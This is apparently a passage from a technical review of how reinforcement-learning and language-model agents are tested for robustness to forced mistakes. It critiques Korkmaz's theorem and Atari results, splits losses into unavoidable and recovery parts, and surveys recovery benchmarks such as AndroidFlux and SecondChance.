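The best policy takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. It earns 0.01 at every step, so its value is $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$. Taking action 2 in the first state and then following this policy has a value of $-0.90 + 0.99 \times 1 = 0.09$. The same calculation for action 3 gives 0.10. Korkmaz writes these two lower values as $\eta$ and $\delta$.

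The agent estimates values with a linear formula that has one set of weights per action and uses the same weights in both states. Suppose training starts from the weights that give exact values, increases the weights for actions 1 and 2 by a fraction $\lambda = 0.1$, and reduces the weights for action 3 by the same fraction. The table compares the estimates in the first state when an attacker can move the observation by up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It also includes a variant that leaves the weights for action 3 unchanged.

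| Weights | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Ordinary loss | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | −1.7717 | −1.7717 |
| Reordered | 1.1 | 0.099 | 0.09 | 0.0067 | −1.9709 | −1.9642 |
| Action 3 unchanged | 1.1 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.0060 | −1.9703 | −1.9643 |

The reordered weights have a lower total loss than the exact ones, although they overestimate the best action by 10% and rank action 3 last when action 2 is the worst. The order changes because the states share weights. Action 1 is the best action in one state and the worst in the other, so raising its estimate where it is best also raises it where it is worst. Action 2 has the same problem with the states swapped, while action 3 is not the best in either state.

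Forcing the last-ranked action on one step would cause a loss of 0.90 instead of 0.91, a tiny difference in practice. The example proves that an estimate-based test can choose the wrong action, but not that the mistake is large enough to explain the Atari results.

It also doesn't prove that training tends to produce the wrong order. Korkmaz's theorem states that, for some game, there is a set of weights that has a lower total loss than the exact values but overestimates the best action and reorders the others. The weights in the last row of the table have a slightly lower loss still and keep the correct order. The theorem doesn't establish which weights training will reach, or how often a neural network playing Atari will reorder its actions.

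The written proof also needs a small repair. Its last step says that the penalty falls by more than $\lambda$ when the weights change. From the proof's own terms, the fall is

$$R(\theta^*) - R(\theta) = 2\big[\lambda(1-\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon) + \delta - (1+\lambda)\eta\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ are the exact weights and $\theta$ the reordered ones. This is sure to exceed $\lambda$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/(2\sqrt 2)$, or about 0.35, whereas the proposition it relies on allows values up to about 0.71. With the numbers above and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the penalty falls by only 0.061, less than the 0.1 that the proof asserts.

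The theorem itself still holds. The ordinary loss rises by less than $4\lambda^2$, so it is enough for the penalty to fall by that much. For any $\varepsilon$ in the wider range, it does if $\lambda$ is below $(1-\sqrt 2\,\varepsilon)/2$ and $\eta$ and $\delta$ are close enough together.

More substantially, Korkmaz's version of the penalty leaves out the floor at $-c$. If the floor were −0.1, for example, the preferred action's lead under the exact weights would already be large enough to reach it. The penalty would then be the same for all three rows, and the exact weights would have the lowest total loss. Dividing every reward in the game by ten would shrink the leads below 0.1 and restore the effect, so the floor doesn't refute the theorem. But the original penalty can cause reordering only where the preferred action's lead is still smaller than $c$.

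### Sturdier policy or worse ranking?

The next table shows four invented agents with four actions each. The numbers are the true losses from forcing an action for one step, and each agent ranks its actions by its own estimates.

| Forced action | Agent E | Agent F | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked second | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Ranked third | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ranked last | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
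| Uniform random | 3.75 | 2 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Truly worst | 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Agents F, G and H all look sturdier than agent E when the tester forces the last-ranked action. Agent F really is sturdier. Agent G has the same policy as E and is exactly as vulnerable, but its estimates rank the most harmful action second, so the test forces a less harmful one. Agent H has no good alternative to its chosen action, but its worst action is less harmful than E's.

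The robust agents lose more than standard agents from second-ranked actions and less from last-ranked ones, and Korkmaz argues from this that the robust agents' values are inaccurate. The larger loss from second-ranked actions means the robust agents aren't simply like F, since a generally sturdier policy should lose less in both tests. But H shows the same pattern relative to E, even though H ranks its actions with perfect accuracy. Comparing two agents therefore can't establish that one of them ranks its actions badly, because they follow different policies and may face different losses.

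The inversion within the robust agents is better evidence. Only G loses more from its second-ranked action than from its last-ranked one, and accurate values can't produce that result when the tester forces a single step. Korkmaz describes such a single-step test but reports curves from forcing many steps. With repeated forcing, accurate values can produce an inversion. In the earlier example, turning towards a cliff did less harm than tripping after one forced step, but more once another forced step followed.

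One of Korkmaz's figures partly answers this objection by showing that a robust agent loses less from last-ranked actions than from second-ranked ones at every forcing rate, including low rates, where forced steps seldom interact. Even a ranking that is correct for the training rewards may be wrong for the test, because Atari agents usually learn from clipped, discounted rewards, while the test counts game points. Clipping can't explain the inversion in *Freeway*, because each crossing earns a single point. Discounting might contribute, but the most likely explanation is that the robust agents' rankings are at least partly wrong.

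The published areas also undermine the idea that these agents are sturdier against harmful actions. A tester looking for the worst case should keep whichever rule does more damage:

| Game | Larger area, standard training | Larger area, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| *BankHeist* | 0.398 | 0.449 |
| *RoadRunner* | 0.393 | 0.414 |
| *Freeway* | 0.311 | 0.351 |

The robust agents now lose more in every game, although the difference in *RoadRunner* is only slightly larger than its standard error. These figures are lower bounds because *BankHeist* and *RoadRunner* normally have eighteen actions, and an untested action may be worse for either agent.

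Even in *Freeway*, where the robust agent had the smaller drop when forced to take its last-ranked action, it may not have scored higher. In clean runs, Zhang, Chen and colleagues' standard agent averaged 34 crossings and their robust agent 30. If Korkmaz's agents had similar clean scores, the areas imply that the standard agent averaged about 23.4 crossings across all forcing rates and the robust one about 22.8.

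As in the 2021 paper, the standard errors don't cover variation between separately trained agents. The pattern is less likely to be due to chance because it appears in three games, but results from several independently trained agents per game would be stronger evidence.

### The test without the agent's estimates

Korkmaz reports no test with uniformly random actions. Such a test would be the easiest useful addition, because a random draw doesn't depend on the agent's estimates. In the table of invented agents, E and G lose the same amount under random forcing, which shows that they are equally vulnerable, while F loses much less.

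If the robust and standard agents lost equally from random actions, the robust agents' smaller drop from last-ranked actions would probably come from their ranking. If the robust agents also lost less from random actions, at least part of the difference would come from the policy. A moderate difference would not be strong evidence, since agent H's loss from random actions falls between those of F and G.

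Random forcing would also allow a check within a single agent. By the lower limit derived earlier for low forcing rates, the truly worst action must cause a drop at least 1.5 times as large as a random one does in *Freeway*, and about 1.06 times as large with eighteen actions. If the last-ranked action causes a clearly smaller drop than this, the estimates are failing to identify the worst action. The check can miss errors, however. G's last-ranked action causes a drop 1.33 times as large as a random one does, exactly the minimum for four actions, even though another action causes a drop almost twice as large.

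*Freeway* has three actions, so the missing random-action result can be roughly estimated. A uniform draw picks the agent's choice, its second-ranked action or its last-ranked action equally often. When forced steps are rare, the random loss is a third of the sum of the losses from forcing the second-ranked and last-ranked actions. Applying this to the areas gives 0.204 for the standard agent and 0.197 for the robust one, which suggests that the agents are about equally vulnerable and differ mainly in how they rank their alternatives. The estimate is crude because the areas mostly reflect high forcing rates, where losses don't add up this way.

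The same shortcut doesn't work in *BankHeist* or *RoadRunner*, because sixteen of the eighteen ranks are unknown or belong to the agent's own choice. Korkmaz's definition allows a curve for every rank. Forcing each rank in a separate run at a low rate and averaging the losses would give the loss from random actions. The separate results would also show whether the whole ranking is disordered or only its two ends.

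### How much of the wider claim holds up

Korkmaz (2026) draws much broader conclusions from these results, arguing that standard reinforcement learning has an inherent ability to value counterfactual actions (those an agent doesn't take) and that robust training destroys it. The paper also describes robust agents' values for these actions as random, and the conflict between robustness and accurate values as fundamental.

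A systematic effect, such as the penalty pushing down good alternatives, fits the data better than random ranking of the robust agents' inferior actions. If the ranking were random, the second-ranked and last-ranked actions should do about the same damage on average, but the last-ranked action does less in all three games. Chance isn't excluded, because if each game had an even chance of this result, all three would show it one time in eight.

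An experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues also suggests that robust agents' estimates retain some information about harm. Their method, Greedy Worst-Case Reward, tests an agent against altered observations. At each step, the method calculates which actions an attacker might induce and takes the one with the lowest estimated value. They compared this with an exhaustive search over all sequences of such actions, using a RADIAL agent and the first 80 frames of *Freeway*. The two methods agreed in every episode at three of the five noise levels. At the other two they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and in the remaining 3 the greedy method overestimated the worst-case reward.

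That is encouraging for *Freeway*, but the check tested only whether the chicken earned its first point, and the attacker could often induce few or no alternative actions. The result is little evidence of whether estimates can rank eighteen actions over a full game. In *RoadRunner*, the same greedy method reduced a state-adversarial agent's score from 45,870 to 0, so an agent's own estimates can still guide a damaging attack after robust training.

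The evidence that standard agents value inferior actions accurately is also limited. The two inferior actions tested do almost equal damage in *Freeway*, and ordering two ranks correctly in the other games doesn't show that the ranks in between are correct. Ostrovski and colleagues also found that networks trained on identical data often disagree about rarely chosen actions, which is another reason for doubt. Korkmaz's results are weaker evidence for an inherent ability to value actions accurately than for the claim that standard training preserves more of the ranking than these robust methods do.

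Korkmaz shows that robust agents give their preferred actions higher estimates than standard agents do, despite similar scores. This suggests overestimation, but the standard agents' estimates may be too low, so each agent's estimates should be compared with the returns it earns. Measured returns would also settle a disagreement about RADIAL. Oikarinen and colleagues had stated that RADIAL, unlike the state-adversarial method, doesn't bias the estimates, but Korkmaz's supplement reports higher estimates for RADIAL too. Overestimation alone wouldn't affect a forced-action test, however, because adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the ranking unchanged.

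The proof of a fundamental trade-off is another existence result. In Korkmaz's example, two actions have nearly equal true values in one state, $\varepsilon/10$ and 0. If a linear estimate matches these values, changing the observation by less than $\varepsilon$ can reverse the actions' ranking. Raising the two estimates to 0.8 and 0.7 prevents the reversal but overestimates the best action by a factor of $8/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, keeping the best action's estimate at its true value of 0.001 and lowering the other to −0.1 also prevents it. Some inaccuracy is unavoidable in this example, but it can be limited to the inferior action's estimate.

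Korkmaz also compares the agents with people, citing brain-imaging research in which the values of chosen and unchosen options predicted people's decisions. None of the experiments compares an agent's values with a person's, so the claim that standard agents are aligned with human decision-making rests on an analogy.

A bad ranking of inferior actions can still matter in practice. An agent that always takes its preferred action never uses the rest of the ranking, but if a safety filter or a broken control blocks that action, the agent has to take its second choice. The second-ranked areas are then directly relevant, and in *BankHeist* the robust agent's area is more than twice as large.

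The developers of these robust methods do not seem to have published a reply to the 2026 paper. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* cites Korkmaz's earlier finding that robust agents remain sensitive to certain changes in their observations, but that finding concerns a different weakness.

### Finding the worst action by other means

Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a similar problem with attacks on agents' observations. These attacks often use the agent's critic, a network trained to estimate values, to find a damaging change, so they fail if the critic is poor, even if the policy is easy to harm. A standard agent controlling a two-legged robot averaged 4,620 points without an attack, 4,589 under an attack guided by its critic and 4,480 under random noise. The critic therefore guided the attack no better than chance, partly because it estimated the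 value of states rather than actions.

They then froze the policy and trained a new network to estimate its action values, with a penalty that kept the estimates stable when the action changed slightly. An attack guided by this network reduced the score to 914. The agent was the same in every case, so it had appeared robust to the first attack only because that attack was weak.

A tester could adapt this idea to forced actions, but the new network would need data on what happens after actions the agent wouldn't choose. A frozen Atari agent that always takes its preferred action doesn't produce that data. The tester would have to occasionally force a random action, let the agent continue undisturbed, and train the network on the resulting returns.

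Running rollouts of every action from a sample of saved states measures those returns directly. With eighteen actions and the 459-step rollouts described earlier, one rollout per action takes 8,262 simulated steps per state, or about 8.3 million for a thousand states. One rollout per action is enough if the game and the policy are both deterministic. Otherwise more are needed, and ten per action would take about 83 million steps for the same thousand states.

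Such a sample would separate the two terms in the formula at the start of this section. It would show the loss from the truly worst action in each state and how much of that loss the last-ranked action misses. Reporting the missed loss is better than counting ranking errors, because a count gives the same weight to swapping two actions worth 0.09 and 0.10 as to swapping a harmless move with a fatal one.

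A check that takes less work is to use one agent's ranking to attack another. In each state the robust agent reaches, the tester forces it to take the action that the standard agent's network ranks last. The tester then swaps the agents and repeats the test. Together with the tests that use each agent's own ranking, this gives four combinations of agent and ranking. If the robust agent resembles F, the standard agent's ranking can't cause a loss of more than 5 points on a single forced step. If it resembles G, using E's ranking raises the loss from 5 to 9.

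Ranking the robust agent's actions by the standard agent's values introduces other errors. Those values are calculated for the case where the standard agent continues playing, and the robust agent may reach states that the standard agent seldom saw in training. A small loss is therefore inconclusive, but a larger loss than the robust agent's own ranking produced would show that more harmful actions were available than the ones it ranked worst.

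A trained adversary can choose which actions to force without using either agent's value estimates. Testing the robust and standard agents against equally trained adversaries, and against random actions forced at the same rates, would show whether the robust agent's smaller drop when forced to take its own last-ranked actions reflects any protection.

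## Is the loss due to the forced action or to a failure to recover?

Usually both contribute, but the size of the loss doesn't show how much is due to each. A forced action may lose points that no player could win back, or it may leave the agent in a position from which a better player would easily recover. To separate the two effects, the tester has to compare the agent's play with the best possible play from the same states.

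### Splitting the loss from one forced action

Let $V^*(s)$ be the return an optimal agent can expect from state $s$ without interference, and $Q^*(s,b)$ the return it can expect after a forced action $b$. The tested agent's corresponding values are $V^\pi(s)$ and $Q^\pi(s,b)$. Adding and subtracting the optimal values gives

$$\underbrace{V^\pi(s)-Q^\pi(s,b)}_{\text{agent's loss}} = \underbrace{V^*(s)-Q^*(s,b)}_{\text{optimal agent's loss}} + \underbrace{Q^*(s,b)-Q^\pi(s,b)}_{\text{shortfall after}} - \underbrace{\big[V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)\big]}_{\text{shortfall before}}.$$

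Suppose an optimal agent can expect 100 points before the forced action and 90 after it, while the tested agent can expect 80 before and 40 after. The tested agent loses 40 points, which split as

$$40 = 10 + 50 - 20.$$

The optimal agent would also have lost 10 points, so that part of the loss was unavoidable. The tested agent lost the other 30 because it fell further behind optimal play, from 20 points behind in clean runs to 50 after the forced action.

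The same three-part split applies to a whole test, because each forced step contributes its own action gap to the exact formula for the loss, and each gap can be split this way.

A loss is "unavoidable" here only given the state in which the tester interferes. On the ten-step ledge described earlier, the fatal action loses 90 points, and no agent could recover any of them. An agent that had taken the corridor would never have faced that loss. This split leaves out how much an agent loses by choosing the ledge, which the earlier comparison with the robust policy measures.

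Three more invented cases show how the game can distort the result:

| Game and agent | Optimal value, before and after | Agent's value, before and after | Agent's loss | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiving game, poor agent | 100, 98 | 30, 28 | 2 | 2 + 70 − 70 |
| Unforgiving game, good agent | 100, 20 | 98, 19 | 79 | 80 + 1 − 2 |
| Unforgiving game, hopeless agent | 100, 20 | 5, 5 | 0 | 80 + 15 − 95 |

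In the forgiving game, a mistake does almost no damage, so the poor agent looks robust even though it earns less than a third of the available points. The good agent loses four fifths of its score, which makes it look fragile even though it plays almost perfectly from the bad position. The hopeless agent loses nothing because its score was already close to zero. Its shortfall shrinks from 95 to 15, but only because the forced action removed points it would never have earned. A tester should therefore report the shortfall after the forced action as well as how much it changed.

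When two agents take the same forced action in the same state, the loss an optimal agent would suffer cancels out of the comparison, so the difference between their losses comes entirely from the agents. It doesn't cancel when the agents play different games or when their policies take them to different states before the tester interferes.

### Taking over in *Amidar*

Witty and colleagues looked for recovery failures in *Amidar*, a game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid and scores by covering each segment for the first time. The episode ends if the player touches any of the five enemies. The researchers wrote their own copy of the game, so they could edit the board as well as force actions.

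Agents entered off-policy states in three ways. In the first, the agent took the burst of 10 or 20 random actions described earlier, after 100 to 900 steps of normal play. In the second, it took over partway through a recorded human game. In the third, it took over from an agent with a different network or training method.

They also tested unreachable states, which are valid positions that no sequence of moves could produce from the game's normal start. They created these states before play began by removing up to four enemies, shifting one enemy along its path, adding a line segment, filling in up to four segments, or moving the player's starting position.

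One of their measures is the total reward the agent earns from the new state onwards. The other is the value estimate error, which is the agent's estimate of the state's value minus its actual expected return. If the agent in the first example still expected 80 points after the forced action, its error would be 40. The error doesn't measure recovery, because an agent that correctly expected 40 points would have no error but would still be 50 points short of optimal play.

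The agent overestimated its prospects in unreachable states as well as off-policy ones, and it tended to earn least in the conditions where it overestimated most. Unfamiliar states could cause both the overestimates and the poor play, so the correlation doesn't prove that one caused the other. The network's internal activity supports the explanation that unfamiliarity caused both, because it differed most from activity in training in the conditions where the agent did worst.

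Failures were more severe in unreachable states than after random actions or takeovers. With segments filled in or the starting position moved, the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering a single segment. In one case, filling in one segment cut the agent's reward about tenfold, even though it left the agent closer to finishing the level.

An agent may earn low reward because the new state is harder, rather than because it recovered badly. To separate these causes, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent in each kind of edited state. These agents earned 94% of the baseline reward with an added segment, 90% with a moved starting position, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy. Since high scores were possible in those conditions, much of the original agent's loss was avoidable.

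With enemies removed, however, the benchmark agent earned only 14% of the baseline reward. Having fewer enemies should make the game easier, so the most likely explanation is that this agent trained badly. A benchmark agent's low score therefore doesn't prove that a loss was unavoidable, although a high score would prove that such a score was achievable.

Agents recovered better after more varied training. One agent took 50 random actions at the start of every training episode, and it beat the baseline in every condition. It earned almost twice as much as the baseline after taking over from humans and in the unreachable states, despite never training on an edited board. Shrinking part of the network also helped, but training until the reward stopped rising made performance slightly worse in unfamiliar states. These results come from a single game, so the size of the benefit may differ in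 other games.

### What a passed test leaves untested

An agent can pass a forced-action test at every forcing rate and still fail when someone edits the board to fill in a line segment, because no forced action can produce that board. A low forcing rate also leaves many reachable states untested. If an agent quickly corrects each mistake, a 1% forcing rate seldom takes it far from its usual route, whereas a person's game may differ from the agent's in hundreds of decisions.

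*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* shows that an agent that tolerates disturbed actions may not cope with changes to the game. Its agents had trained with sticky actions, so they had practised recovering from moves they didn't choose. All of them still scored lower on average when the researchers changed the games, even though most of the changes made the games easier. One type of agent remained above expert human level on average.

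In one modified version of *Pong*, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Earlier research had found that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is, because the opponent normally follows the ball. The tested agent can't stop the opponent from following the ball, so forcing the agent's actions wouldn't reveal this reliance on the paddle. In the same study, 128 people each practised one of 15 games and then played a variation of it. They adapted far better than the agents did.

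### Estimating recovery without optimal values

Nobody knows the optimal values for a game as large as *Amidar*, but a tester can measure the agent's own loss by running rollouts from a saved state with and without the forced action. To separate the loss due to the forced action from the loss due to the agent's failure to recover, the tester also needs to know how well another player could have done from the same states.

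A planner can help by searching the simulator for good continuations after the forced action. If it finds one worth 85 points and the agent averages 40, the agent's shortfall is at least 45 points. In a game with random events, the planner must not have access to the outcomes of those events in advance, or its score will overstate what was achievable. The unavoidable loss is harder to bound because it is the difference between two optimal values, and the planner may underestimate either one.

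Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, checked whether a task could still be solved after a given sequence of actions. They used exact calculations for a small grid game and a planner for ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. This check identifies positions from which the task can no longer be solved, but it doesn't show how difficult the task is from the remaining positions.

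Testers can also use a strong agent as the reference, replacing the optimal values in the loss equation with that agent's values. The equation still holds because the reference values cancel, but a part of the loss can now be negative if the reference plays worse than the tested agent. The result measures how well the tested agent recovers compared with that reference, rather than with perfect play.

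In one of Liao and Liang's examples, a language model with seven billion parameters had failed a household task. They returned to three points in its attempt and tried a total of 18 replacement actions. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-flash, completed the task from every branch, including those that kept the original action. So none of the three original actions had made the task impossible, and the smaller model failed because of what it did afterwards.

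However, a reference agent's rollouts can't replace the tested agent's own, because a stronger agent may succeed from states that a weaker one can't handle. On 60 failed household tasks, Liao and Liang chose replacement actions for a model using either its own rollouts or those of a model twice its size. The smaller model's probability of success was 0.25 lower with actions chosen from the larger model's rollouts than with those chosen from its own.

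Using several reference agents makes it less likely that all of them will miss a way to recover. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restarted simulated robots from positions where a policy had gone wrong. On one of the two platforms tested, the policies that had made the errors recovered in only 15% to 20% of trials, while other policies recovered in 58% to 70% from the same groups of positions, so many of the failures were avoidable.

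The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original policies, because the researchers chose positions from which those policies had already failed. They also kept only positions from which their reference policies succeeded in between 10% and 90% of trials. The results therefore don't measure how often a robot recovers from a typical disturbance, but they do show that success in clean runs doesn't reliably predict recovery. On the other platform, a policy that succeeded in 98.8% of clean runs recovered in 48.0% of trials, while one that succeeded in 94.2% of clean runs recovered in 64.4% of trials.

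Some researchers test recovery only on tasks the agent can do without interference, to avoid counting failures that would have happened anyway. *UndoBench* (2026) reports that tool-using language-model agents completed 83.5% of trials when no fault was added and 46.7% of those same trials when one was. This method can exaggerate the loss if success is partly luck, because some of the trials would have failed on a second attempt even without a fault. Repeating the fault-free run would show how many.

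### Forcing a mistake on a language-model agent

In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran a test very close to a single-step forced-action test on agents that operate an Android phone. They recorded failed attempts at tasks and marked the first wrong action in each. They then replayed an attempt and handed the phone to the tested agent either just before or just after the wrong action. They rewrote the recorded history in the tested agent's own format, so the mistake appeared as one of that agent's past actions.

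The success rate from just before the mistake estimates $V^\pi(s)$, and the rate from just after it estimates $Q^\pi(s,b)$. The difference estimates the loss from one forced action. That action is a mistake that a real agent made, rather than a random action or the worst one available.

The table gives results for five of the agents on 312 cases in which an AI system marked the first error. The last column gives the loss on 65 replayed cases that people marked. The losses are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

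| Agent | Success from just before | Success from just after | Loss | Loss, 65 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 69.9% | 67.0% | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.3% | 61.5% | −3.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 Computer Use | 57.7% | 40.1% | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.1% | 37.8% | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4% | 27.2% | 13.1 | 16.9 |

MobileRun is a program that directs a general-purpose model and revises its plans along the way. It has the highest success rates, so it can serve as the reference. For GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, the loss in the larger set splits as

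$$13.1 = 2.9 + 39.7 - 29.5.$$

MobileRun also loses about 3 points after the mistake, so the other 10 points of GUI-Owl-7B's 13-point loss come from falling further behind MobileRun. GUI-Owl-7B's loss is large in both sets of cases, but the 17.6-point loss for Gemini Flash 3.5 Computer Use disappears in the smaller set, so that loss is weak evidence of poor recovery. Differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

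The choice of baseline also matters. GUI-Owl-7B completed 57% of the tasks when it started them itself, but only 40% when it took over just before the mistake. It may have done worse because it inherited another agent's work at a difficult moment, and the two figures also weight the tasks differently. Comparing the success rate after the mistake with the rate from a fresh start would have wrongly attributed this 17-point gap to the forced action.

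Lim and colleagues included only errors they considered recoverable, so the results exclude the mistakes with the largest unavoidable losses. About 9% of the steps the AI system marked as errors were not errors according to human labels. Earlier mistakes caused larger losses, lowering performance by an average of 8.8 points across the tested agents when they came after at most three steps, compared with 3.4 points when they came after at least seven.

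An experiment can also remove the unavoidable loss by design. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They replaced a chosen fraction of a model's past answers with wrong ones, then scored each new answer only on whether it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A perfect model would lose nothing under this rule, so any loss comes from how the tested model responds to the errors.

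Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the fraction of wrong answers in the history rose, even in larger models. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. Accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the first even when the history contained no errors, so a fair test of the effect of errors compares histories of equal length.

### Undoing the mistake or finishing the task

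Before testing any agent, a tester can check whether a mistake with lasting effects can be repaired. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, did this for 129 mistakes that language-model agents had made while using software tools, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They found a working repair for 57 of the mistakes, proved that 15 were impossible to repair, and couldn't settle the other 57. Twelve models then took over from the moment after a mistake, and none repaired any of the 15 proved impossible.

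The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered from 16% of the 75 mistakes it faced without help, and from 27% with repair instructions. A full recovery meant repairing the mistake, finishing the task and, in settings with a user, telling the user what had gone wrong. With instructions, the model recovered from 54% of the mistakes that had a known repair. The remaining mistakes in that group could also be repaired, though the whole task may still have been impossible to complete. Telling the models that a mistake had happened, or even where, made little difference to most of them, so failing to notice the mistake was not their only problem.

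The task score can also miss damage altogether. In one test environment, 84 runs completed the task, but 40 of them left the original mistake in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. If the performance drop is measured by task success, all 40 count as recoveries.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter measure. A second policy took one or five off-task actions on a computer before returning control to the tested agent. The agent counted as recovered only if it restored the earlier state closely enough that replaying the rest of its original successful actions completed the task. The strongest open-source agent managed this less than 1% of the time when left to continue by itself. An agent can often reach its goal by another route without going back, so this result doesn't mean the agent would have failed 99% of the tasks.

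Correcting a mistake doesn't guarantee success either. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models Dokme and colleagues tested, corrected ten mistakes in customer-service tasks when given repair instructions, but it didn't achieve the user's goal in any of those cases.
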